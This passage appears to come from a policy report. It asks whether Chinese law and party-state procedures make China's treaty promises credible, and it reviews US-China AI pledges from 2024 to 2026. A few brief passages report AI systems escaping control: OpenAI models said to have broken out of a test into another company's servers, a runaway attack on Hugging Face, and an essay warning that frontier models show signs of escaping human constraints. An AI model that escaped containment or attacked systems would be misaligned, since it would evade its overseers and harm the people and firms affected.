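Notice periods provide some protection even when a president is not concerned about the country's reputation. In July 2020, Trump gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, but Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day in office. To complete a withdrawal within a four-year term, a president must give notice in the first three years if the notice period is one year, or in the first three and a half if it is six months. Trump gave notice on the climate convention early enough for the withdrawal to take effect almost two years before his term ends.

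With a longer notice period, more withdrawals would take effect only after an election. Governments may accept a long notice period in a climate agreement, but they are less likely to in an arms treaty, where waiting could be dangerous if the other side is cheating. A government can also use the notice period to prepare to do what the treaty forbids. On August 18, 2019, 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometers.

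## What legal codification commits a party-state to

Article 19 of China's Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (1990) requires the government to leave a treaty by the same procedure it used to join, so if the legislature approved the treaty, it must also approve the withdrawal. The US Constitution has no rule on leaving treaties, but Koh has proposed a mirror principle for the United States that is close to the Chinese rule.

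On paper, Chinese law protects a treaty against withdrawal better than American practice does. But China is a party-state, in which one ruling party directs the government, the legislature and the courts. If the same leaders control every body that has to agree, a foreign government may learn little from those bodies' agreement.

### How China makes a treaty

China's constitution divides treaty-making among three state bodies, according to the provisions collected in CIL NUS's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012). The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee has about 175 members and does most of the legislature's work, because the full congress of nearly 3,000 deputies meets only once a year. The president then ratifies the treaties the committee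 has approved. The president has to follow the committee's decision, whereas an American president may still decline to ratify a treaty after the Senate consents.

Under the 1990 law, ministries draft a negotiating text and the State Council approves it. If the talks lead to major changes, the text goes back to the State Council. The steps after signature depend on the kind of agreement.

| Kind of agreement | Who decides after signature | What it covers |
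| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty or important agreement | The Standing Committee; the president then ratifies | Peace, friendship, borders, extradition, anything inconsistent with Chinese law |
| Agreement needing approval | The State Council | Less important agreements for which State Council rules or the parties require approval |
| Other agreement | Nobody; ministries only file or register the text | Mostly routine business |

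The 1990 list does not name arms control or technology, but it includes any agreement the parties have decided must be ratified. A foreign government that wants a Standing Committee vote can therefore ask for a ratification clause.

The State Council added more detailed rules that took effect in January 2023. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reports that they list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. Government lawyers have to review a treaty before China signs it, and consult the Ministry of Justice if a provision contradicts domestic law. The rules also set time limits for each step, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022). These checks should make involuntary defection less likely, since officials look for legal obstacles before China makes a commitment.

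The Standing Committee passed *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* in 2023. Article 30 requires the state to fulfill its treaties in good faith but also says that treaties may not contravene the constitution. Mo (2025), in a journal article with the same title as the statute, describes this as the first time a Chinese statute has explicitly stated how treaties rank against the constitution. Article 31 adds that carrying out a treaty must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests.

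A Chinese official who wanted to stop complying with almost any security agreement could cite Article 31, even though the same statute instructs officials to comply. Citing it would not excuse China under international law, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, which China joined in 1997, bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty.

### Where the Party decides

Article 5 of the Foreign Relations Law explicitly places foreign relations under the "centralized and overall leadership" of the Communist Party. Article 9 gives strategy and policy making to a central leading body for foreign affairs. In practice, this body is a Party commission headed by Xi Jinping, who is both the Party's general secretary and China's president.

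The State Council's 2022 rules require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua. Party leaders have therefore had the chance to stop or change such a treaty before the Standing Committee votes on it. The Standing Committee's chairman is also one of the Party's most senior leaders.

The same arrangement applies to domestic rules. A 2023 draft of the State Council Organic Law required the cabinet to carry out the Central Committee's decisions, and the legislature adopted the revised law the next year. Since 2018, under State Council Order No. 695, officials who write rules to accompany laws on political matters have had to report those rules to the Central Committee or the Party committee at their own level.

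The NPC Standing Committee is not known to have ever voted down a treaty. Its March 2023 work report listed decisions to ratify or join 14 treaties and important agreements (NPC Standing Committee, 2023). In an article on the 1990 law, the Korea Legislation Research Institute concluded that China seems to follow the ratification procedure at least in form, but that nobody could realistically expect its legislature, which has no opposition party, to act like South Korea's.

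The Standing Committee has occasionally rejected other measures. In April 1999, a change to the highway law that would have replaced road tolls with a fuel tax won 77 votes when it needed 78. It passed that October. So members can vote no, at least on a tax that the leadership does not treat as a test of loyalty, but the leadership would treat a major treaty with the United States as one.

China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. By 2000, Chinese officials were saying that the government had submitted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty to the legislature, which has still not approved it. Most outsiders attribute this delay to leaders waiting for the United States, not to resistance from legislators.

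An extradition treaty between China and Australia shows the difference an opposition makes to ratification. The two governments signed it in 2007, and China's Standing Committee ratified it in 2008. In 2017 the Australian government withdrew the treaty from parliament because it was about to lose the vote.

### What a foreign government can learn from the vote

Skeptics argue that approval by a body that never refuses is neither a signal nor a check. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 60% chance that China will keep a promise. If the Standing Committee approves every treaty it receives, approval is equally likely whether or not China will comply, and the estimate should stay at 60%. If a legislature instead approved 80% of the promises its country would keep and 40% of those it would break, its approval would raise the estimate to 75%.

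Chinese leaders only have to put an item on the agenda, so the vote also takes very little of the effort that makes a Senate vote a signal in Martin's model.

Party leaders' decision to submit a treaty for ratification may be informative even if the legislature's vote is not. China's leaders signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but chose not to have it ratified. Suppose leaders submit 90% of the treaties they intend to keep and 50% of those they don't. If a foreign government thought there was a 60% chance that they intended to keep a treaty, learning that they had submitted it would raise that estimate to 73%. But submission reflects the current leaders' choice, so it is weak evidence of what a later leader will do.

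### Uses of law that do not depend on a check

Other scholars think law can make an autocracy's promises more reliable even when no legislature or court can overrule the leadership. Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa's *Rule by Law* (2008), a collection of studies of courts in authoritarian states, explains that rulers use courts to control opponents, claim legitimacy, make officials obey, reassure investors and settle disagreements within the regime.

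Egypt's government set up a constitutional court in 1979, partly to reassure investors after years of nationalization. The court protected property, but it also struck down election laws, which led to the dissolution of parliament in 1987 and 1990. In the early 2000s the government brought the court under control by appointing a new chief justice from outside it. The regime had tolerated real legal limits for two decades because they were useful, and it removed them when they became threatening.

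For an international agreement, the most useful of these functions is probably making officials obey. Chinese leaders cannot watch every ministry, province and company, but with a statute, thousands of officials know what to enforce without separate orders from Beijing. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the central government reviewed or revised more than 2,000 laws and regulations. Foreign exporters could then cite a specific rule when they complained to an official, instead of a general promise of openness.

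Ozone protection shows both the value and the limits of such rules. China agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, attributed at least 40% to 60% of a later rise in global emissions to eastern China. Factories there were evidently breaking Chinese law. After outsiders exposed the problem in 2018, the authorities cracked down and emissions fell.

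Domestic law gave the authorities grounds to punish the factories, but the prohibition alone had not been enough. Foreign measurements helped a government that seems to have wanted to comply, or at least had no strong reason not to. They would have achieved much less if Beijing had ordered the production.

Law can also record a bargain among leaders. Once the Party has approved a policy and the legislature has published it, an official who objects may find it harder to reopen. Publication also helps outsiders notice later changes, because amending a statute usually requires another public act, while a government can abandon a private assurance without their knowledge. However, the government can still ignore the statute without amending it.

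### Who could punish a leader for breaking a promise?

A leader's promise is more credible if someone at home can and would punish the leader for breaking it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models leaders who need supporters to win power and promise to reward them afterwards. Once in power, a leader is tempted to save money by cheating them one at a time. If the supporters meet regularly in a court or council, they can learn that the leader has cheated one of them, and all refuse to fight for him against the next challenger. The leader benefits from creating such a body, even though it could bring him down, because people will not risk much for a leader whom nobody can punish.

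In *Investment without democracy* (2011), Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer made a similar argument about private investment. Suppose a ruler can seize a factory worth 10, and each investor's future investment is worth 4 to the ruler. If only the factory's owner learns of the seizure and stops investing, the ruler still gains 6. But if ten investors share information through a party and all stop investing, the ruler loses 40 to gain 10, and so has no reason to seize the factory. Gehlbach and Keefer illustrate the model with the Chinese Communist Party, which became more institutionalized after Mao Zedong's death. In a later study of many autocracies, they found more private investment where the ruling party was already old when the current leader took office.

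These models explain a leader's promises to Party insiders. A foreign government is not represented in the Party, and Party members may not mind if they learn that their leader has deceived it. They will punish him only if they valued the broken agreement or see the breach as a warning that he will cheat them next.

Yuhua Wang's *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015) argues that rulers respect the law when they need the cooperation of organized groups that own valuable, mobile assets and lack political connections. Well-connected investors can ask an official for help, but those without connections want fair courts and may leave if they don't get them. Wang compared regions of China and found better enforcement of the law where there were many foreign investors than where Chinese investors dominated. But foreign investors may also choose places that already have good courts, which makes it harder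 to establish that their presence improved enforcement.

Wang found only a partial rule of law, in which courts treat people fairly in commercial cases but not political ones. By analogy, a foreign government is best protected when it can keep withholding something China wants. But much of the credibility then comes from the threat to withhold it, and the law mainly helps Beijing carry out its side of the agreement.

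Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, tested whether autocrats can make threats as credible as democratic leaders can. Weeks argued that they can only if people at home are able to coordinate against the leader, those people dislike the leader backing down, and foreigners can see that punishment is possible. Senior members of an established ruling party can often coordinate, while a personal dictator's associates may be too dependent on him or too afraid to do so.

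Weeks examined military disputes between 1946 and 1999 to see how often the target of a threat or use of force responded militarily. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states, though personal dictatorships did worse. Downes and Sechser (2012) objected in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* that many disputes in such data involve no explicit threat, so a military response does not show that the target disbelieved a threat.

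Even if Weeks is right, it is uncertain where China now belongs. Xi has concentrated power in his own hands, which may have made it harder for other leaders to coordinate against him. Foreigners also see very little of how China's senior leaders deal with one another. And Weeks's result concerns threats, which people at home may want a leader to carry out. They might applaud a leader who abandons a limit on China's own power.

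### Threats written into law

On March 14, 2005, the National People's Congress passed the Anti-Secession Law by 2,896 votes to none, with two abstentions. Under Article 8, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major incident leading to secession occurs, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted. The State Council and the Party-controlled Central Military Commission decide what to do and then report to the Congress's Standing Committee.

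The leaders decide whether the conditions for using force exist, even though the word "shall" makes the threat look automatic. An early test came in February 2006, when Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, announced that a council created to promote unification would cease to function. Beijing condemned the decision but did not treat it as a reason to use force, and it could hold back without repealing or plainly violating the law.

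Passing the law hurt China abroad by helping persuade European governments to postpone lifting their ban on arms sales to the country. The law also guides Chinese officials. In June 2024, China's highest court, its prosecutors and several ministries cited it in guidelines for punishing supporters of Taiwan's independence. A later leader who wanted to drop the threat would have to contradict a statute and explain the change to a public that has heard for decades that Taiwan belongs to China.

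North Korea went further in a law of September 8, 2022, which lists conditions for using nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers the command of North Korea's nuclear forces, the law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. Kim Jong Un said the law made the country's nuclear status irreversible.

Kim's record gives little support to the idea that a North Korean statute binds him. A 2013 law declared North Korea a nuclear weapons state, and it was still in force in June 2018, when Kim signed a statement with President Trump promising to work toward the complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula. He did not keep the promise, but the law had not stopped him from making it. The 2022 law also leaves all decisions on nuclear weapons to him.

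The automatic strike is still a serious threat because it could change what military officers do if Kim is dead or out of contact. Its credibility depends on orders and equipment that foreigners cannot inspect. They can learn from the published law what North Korea wants them to expect, which is useful for deterrence whether or not the system exists.

Both laws therefore seem to strengthen threats somewhat, but they are poor evidence that codification would strengthen a promise of restraint. Backing down over Taiwan could anger the Party and the public, and giving up nuclear weapons could endanger Kim's rule. The laws restate what powerful people already wanted. Under an agreement to limit a useful technology, the leadership would have to keep a promise that many leaders might later prefer to break.

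### Hong Kong

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration, which Britain and China signed in December 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy and keep its capitalist system and way of life for 50 years after China took over the territory in 1997. The National People's Congress approved the declaration the next spring and wrote these policies into domestic law in the Basic Law of 1990. The promise was thus set out in both a binding treaty, registered with the United Nations, and a detailed implementing statute.

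The Basic Law also left Beijing in control of its meaning. Article 158 gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret it, and Article 159 gives the full congress the power to amend it, though not in ways that contradict China's basic policies for Hong Kong. In 1999 the Standing Committee used its power of interpretation to override a ruling by Hong Kong's highest court on who could live there.

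Much larger changes followed the mass protests of 2019. On June 30, 2020, the Standing Committee unanimously passed a national security law for Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's legislature. In March 2021, it changed the election rules. Voters had directly elected 35 of the 70 legislators; under the new rules they would elect 20 of 90, and a committee would screen all candidates.

Britain declared China in continuing breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration. China says it was restoring order under its own constitution and that Hong Kong is an internal matter. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman had said in 2017 that the Joint Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. But China never withdrew from the treaty, so a database of treaties in force would not show that the commitment had failed.

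None of the legislative procedures slowed the leadership down. The Standing Committee used them to make the changes, and because it also interprets the Basic Law, no Hong Kong court could rule that it had exceeded its authority. The Joint Declaration provided no tribunal to settle disputes. Britain could protest and offer Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship, but it could not make China comply.

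The text still had some effect. Deng Xiaoping, the leader behind the promise, died in February 1997, before China had to carry out any of it, but his successors kept much of it for more than two decades. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs system and common-law courts for commercial disputes. This uneven result fits Wang's account, since investors who could move their money cared most about the parts that survived.

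Beijing's interests explain its treatment of Hong Kong at least as much as the law does. Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18% of mainland China's in 1997 and less than 3% by 2020. As the mainland grew, Beijing had less to lose by damaging Hong Kong, while the 2019 protests made the city's political freedoms look more dangerous to the Party. The legal texts stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain why Beijing's treatment of the city changed when it did.

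### The law of the sea

China signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, and the Standing Committee approved ratification in May 1996. The convention gives coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. It also makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes, although members may exclude some subjects. In 2006 China excluded several, including sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities.

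In 2013 the Philippines started a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea over China's claims in the South China Sea, where Chinese maps show a "nine-dash line" around most of the area. China refused to take part. It argued that the case was about territory, which the convention does not cover, and sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration. But the convention leaves disputes over jurisdiction to the tribunal, which found that it had jurisdiction over much of the case. In July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside the line beyond what the convention allows. China called the award null and void.

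Chinese domestic law had foreshadowed this outcome. In 1998, two years after ratification, the Standing Committee passed a statute on China's economic zone and continental shelf. Under Article 14, the statute does not affect China's historical rights. The implementing law therefore preserved the claim that the tribunal later rejected, and a Chinese official enforcing the nine-dash line could cite the statute as authority.

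China has stayed in the convention and uses its other rules. In October 2016, after a friendly visit by the Philippine president, it let Filipino fishermen return to a disputed shoal. The award required this, but China still did not accept the award. Chinese ships later blocked the fishermen again. Access had improved with the two governments' political relations, without any change in anyone's legal duties.

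Democracies also refuse unwelcome rulings, as the Medellín case shows. But in that case President Bush had tried to comply, and the US Supreme Court explained publicly which law was missing. In the Chinese case, no legislator or court pressed the government to comply with a convention that the Standing Committee had ratified.

### Term limits and continuity of leadership

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. On February 25, 2018, state media published a Party proposal to remove the limit. Two weeks later, the National People's Congress approved it by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. A constitutional amendment requires the votes of two thirds of the deputies, the same fraction that an American treaty requires of the senators present. This requirement did not protect the term limit because nobody could organize a third of the deputies against the Party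 leadership.

China removed its presidential term limit publicly in 2018, so foreign governments learned that Xi might stay beyond 2023 five years before he began a third term as president. The limit had never applied to the more powerful post of Party general secretary, where retirement depended on weaker customs. The published rule was easier for outsiders to track than those customs, but it restrained power less than they may have thought.

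Removing the presidential term limit might seem to make Chinese promises more credible, since the leader who makes a promise is more likely to be in office when it has to be kept. Xi has led the Party since November 2012. Since then, the US presidency has changed parties three times, and American policy on Iran and climate has changed with it. A leader who expects to stay in office also has more reason to protect his reputation.

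The argument depends on the leader not changing his mind. In September 2015, beside President Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. By 2018, with Xi still in power, American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there. Beijing described its installations as defensive, but few foreign governments thought Xi had kept his promise.

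Continuity of leadership will also end at some point, and nobody knows when. Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has no designated successor. Suppose another government wants a promise to last ten years and thinks there is a 50% chance that Xi will be in office for all of them. It estimates the chance of compliance at 80% if he stays and 50% if a successor takes over, which makes the overall chance 65%. Even if the government were certain that Xi would comply if he stayed, the overall chance would be only 75%.

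A new Chinese leader might keep an agreement because it still serves China, but might also want to break with the past. After Mao died in 1976, his successors reversed central parts of his economic and foreign policy within a few years. A foreign government can find out when the next U.S. election is and hear what the candidates think of an agreement, whereas China's leaders may decide suddenly and in private.

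Written law complements continuity of leadership because it could help most when a new leader takes over and the predecessor's personal assurance has lost its value. The new leader would inherit a published obligation, officials who enforce it and companies that have adapted to it. These would not prevent a reversal, as Hong Kong shows, but they could make the agreement easier to keep than to break while the new leader is consolidating power.

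### China's plans for an AI law

China has no single national law devoted to AI. At a press conference on November 3, 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive one. *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Caixin, 2026) reports that he also promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. He gave no date. Sina (2026) reports that the agency also called on countries to address AI's safety problems and develop standards together.

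The government had made this promise before. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and the justice minister spoke of faster work on the subject in March 2026. The planning agency itself had said on July 31 that it would speed up the law, according to TMTPost (2026). A government gives up almost nothing by repeating a promise that has no deadline, and it loses little by delaying the law. Still, the November statement suggests that the leadership continues to want one. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security also called for a system to control AI risks to be created quickly.

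In the meantime, the government relies on regulations and technical standards. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) gives the industry ministry's count. Standards can be very useful in an international agreement because they specify exactly what an engineer has to test. But officials can revise them more easily than a statute, and many Chinese standards are voluntary.

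The text of an AI law would determine what it commits Beijing to. The law could require companies to report large training runs, test their models and let inspectors in, with penalties for refusing. This would help China carry out an agreement with another country, since the government would already have the power to make its companies comply. It could also show the other country which ministry was responsible.

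By itself, however, the law would create no obligation to foreign governments, so they would have no standing to complain if China exempted a favored company. The Standing Committee could amend the law, or the Party could tell officials to enforce it less strictly without amending it. The law might also leave its most important terms for the leadership to define, as the Anti-Secession Law does.

Any assessment of a Chinese AI law should look closely at what it covers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A statute with the same exemption would exclude models that a company used only for its own research, and it might also exclude military systems. Those could be the systems that most concern the United States.

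Chinese legislators normally consider a bill three times and publish drafts for comment, so other governments would have months to see which duties an AI bill gained or lost. If China then signed an agreement inconsistent with the resulting statute, the 1990 treaty law would require the legislature's Standing Committee to approve it. An AI law could thus subject an agreement to formal ratification, though Party leaders would still decide first.

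### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very rapidly, it could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan argued that no country could manage such risks alone.

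The wording was stronger than in a July commentary on the journal's website, published after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into another company's servers. That commentary, Zhong Yan (2026), discussed the loss of human control mainly by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and included a skeptic, while Qing Yuan stated the danger directly. The *Qiushi* website republished the warning in a shorter piece on November 27, so it was probably not a slip by one editor.

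Foreign readers have disagreed about how much this means. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but notes that some may read it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. An article in *Qiushi* shows Party officials which arguments are acceptable and may encourage those who favor stricter rules, but it doesn't give ministries new powers or companies new duties.

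The essay does not propose a pause or a cap on AI development either. Qing Yuan calls for safety "red lines" and for keeping AI under human control, but does not say where the lines are or who would check them. The essay also says that each country should choose its own way of regulating AI and that no one should impose a single model. Zhong Yan was more explicit in July, writing that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI.

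A government hoping for an agreement could use the essay as evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss loss of control openly and so can consider a wider range of proposals seriously. This matters before any question of legal form arises. The essay would not be good evidence that China had accepted a limit. Because trust between the major powers is low, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, none of which would require either country to hold back a frontier model.

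## The AI pledges made and proposed so far, and their legal form

The first limit on AI that the United States and China both accepted concerned nuclear weapons, although Qing Yuan suggested that countries begin with less sensitive subjects. That promise and the ones that followed in 2026 are nonbinding, and neither country's legislature has voted on any of them. American senators and independent researchers have proposed more formal commitments.

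### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments published nearly identical wording in separate summaries and did not sign anything. The statement does not define human control, so an officer with three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy it. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see whether it works that way.

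The promise was easy for Biden to make because his administration had adopted the same policy for American forces in 2022. China had not publicly made such a commitment before. But neither leader probably wanted software to decide when to start a nuclear war, so keeping this promise is poor evidence that either country would keep a more burdensome one.

Congress did not vote on the Lima statement, but it wrote something similar into the annual defense act Biden signed that December. The act declares it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president cannot repeal the provision alone. But it is a statement of policy without penalties, and it makes no commitment to China.

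### The dialogue and the incident channel

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries also warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips, the AI issue on which the two governments disagree most openly.

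Each government announced the outcome of the visit in its own document. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side.

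| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for warnings | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list, published within a day, calls the technology AI throughout.

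This hardly matters while the two governments have promised only to talk, but it would matter a great deal in an agreement that set limits. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so one side could read a limit on SI as covering all AI and the other as covering only the most powerful models. Each could then accuse the other of cheating while believing it had kept its word.

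The AI promises are best understood as nonbinding pledges, because Washington and Beijing issued separate summaries of what their leaders had discussed and did not sign a joint text. Both summaries contain the word "agree", which can indicate a legal obligation, and a document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, but those ministers had all signed the same text. The Chinese summary also records a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication, so the governments were willing to put some subjects into a more formal document.

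The dialogue also started as part of trade diplomacy. Its first session took place during September's economic and trade consultations, according to a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This gave the talks an existing schedule and senior officials to run them, but a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt them even if neither side had a complaint about AI.

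### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link through an executive agreement, a memorandum signed in Geneva in June 1963. An annex specified the equipment, including the cable route and a backup radio circuit. The link outlasted the Soviet Union, which shows that a communication channel can survive for decades without legislative approval.

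The AI channel is much less specific. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff it, which incidents should trigger a warning, or what would happen after an alert. In an interview reported by the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would discuss protocols for the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by groups outside government control. He also blamed OpenAI's management for a runaway attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A similar attack on a Chinese company would seem to be an obvious case for a warning, but nothing published so far requires one.

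Governments want to receive warnings, but sending one may embarrass them or reveal a secret project. Suppose each country has one serious incident a year, and warning the other country about it benefits that country by 5 and harms the sender by 2. If both always send warnings, each gains 3 a year. A government that withholds a warning avoids the immediate harm of 2 but loses the 3 a year if the other side finds out and stops cooperating. If the other side always finds out, sending the warning is better as long as the government expects the channel to last more than eight months. If the other side finds out only 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.9 a year, so sending is better only if the government expects the channel to last more than about two years.

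Many AI incidents happen on a company's own computers, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. A vote in Congress would not make concealment easier to detect. A law requiring companies to report incidents to their own government would help more, since an administration cannot warn others about incidents it does not know about.

Even a working communication channel may go unused in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

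### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not describe the guardrails. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it.

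In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His agreement in November may therefore be a real change, or it may mean only that the guardrails are too vague to constrain anyone.

The more specific promise comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying, in a single sentence, that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later spoke of major military operations.

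These are very different promises. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version, but probably not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised to maintain over nuclear weapons, because a commander who launches an operation is involved even if software then selects every target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

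Beijing's account is even less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military AI or minimum guardrails. The 2024 promise was narrower, but Beijing published it in its own words. If a Chinese commander gave an AI system control of a major operation, American officials who objected could quote only Bessent's account of what was agreed.

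Neither side had to give anything up in Shenzhen. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military pledge. He may be right, since each country has its own reasons to keep people in charge of its weapons. Those reasons would make the pledge easier to believe, but they would also mean it adds little to what the two countries would do anyway.

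At the start of the meeting, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant it as a compliment, but it also suggests that the promises may depend on both men staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Did the November exchange happen?

The one promise in the September texts that outsiders should be able to check is that officials would hold another exchange on AI by the end of November. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

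It is unclear whether they took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI, and the governments may count that conversation as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials or any exchange of testing methods. By contrast, according to Ng, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December and have agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, which could put the AI promises in writing.

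No legislature was involved in any of this. China's Standing Committee had no treaty to ratify, and Trump did not ask Congress for a vote. The State Department may have to report the September arrangement to Congress if it counts as a significant nonbinding instrument. But an understanding that exists only in a cabinet secretary's description of a conversation might not count as an instrument.

### What senators asked for

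On September 23, the day Xi's visit began, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter. The senators wanted the talks to cover monitoring models, human control over autonomous systems and technical ways to verify both sides' compliance.

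This is roughly the early participation that Martin recommends, since the senators stated their conditions while the president could still act on them. But the agreement reached that week contained no standards or verification. The senators also did not say they would vote for a deal that met their conditions. In the passages the committee quotes, they do not ask for a treaty or a vote in Congress. Seventeen senators are half the number needed to block a treaty and 50 short of the number needed to approve one.

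Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had gone further nine days earlier. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) quotes him comparing the task to the nuclear arms agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. If he meant an Article II treaty, the comparison gives some hope for ratification, since the Senate approved the INF Treaty easily. But an AI treaty would probably be harder to verify, because inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them, while a company can copy a model in minutes.

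Republicans have mostly put competition first. Trump cited American leadership as his reason for resisting guardrails, and Bessent argued that American companies need to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. In January 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed prohibiting Americans from helping to develop AI in China, which would have ruled out much ordinary research cooperation. Republican senators could still support an agreement that Trump negotiated himself, and Nixon's experience with SALT I suggests that many might. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, but they would still need many Republican votes to approve a treaty.

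### The Council of Europe's convention

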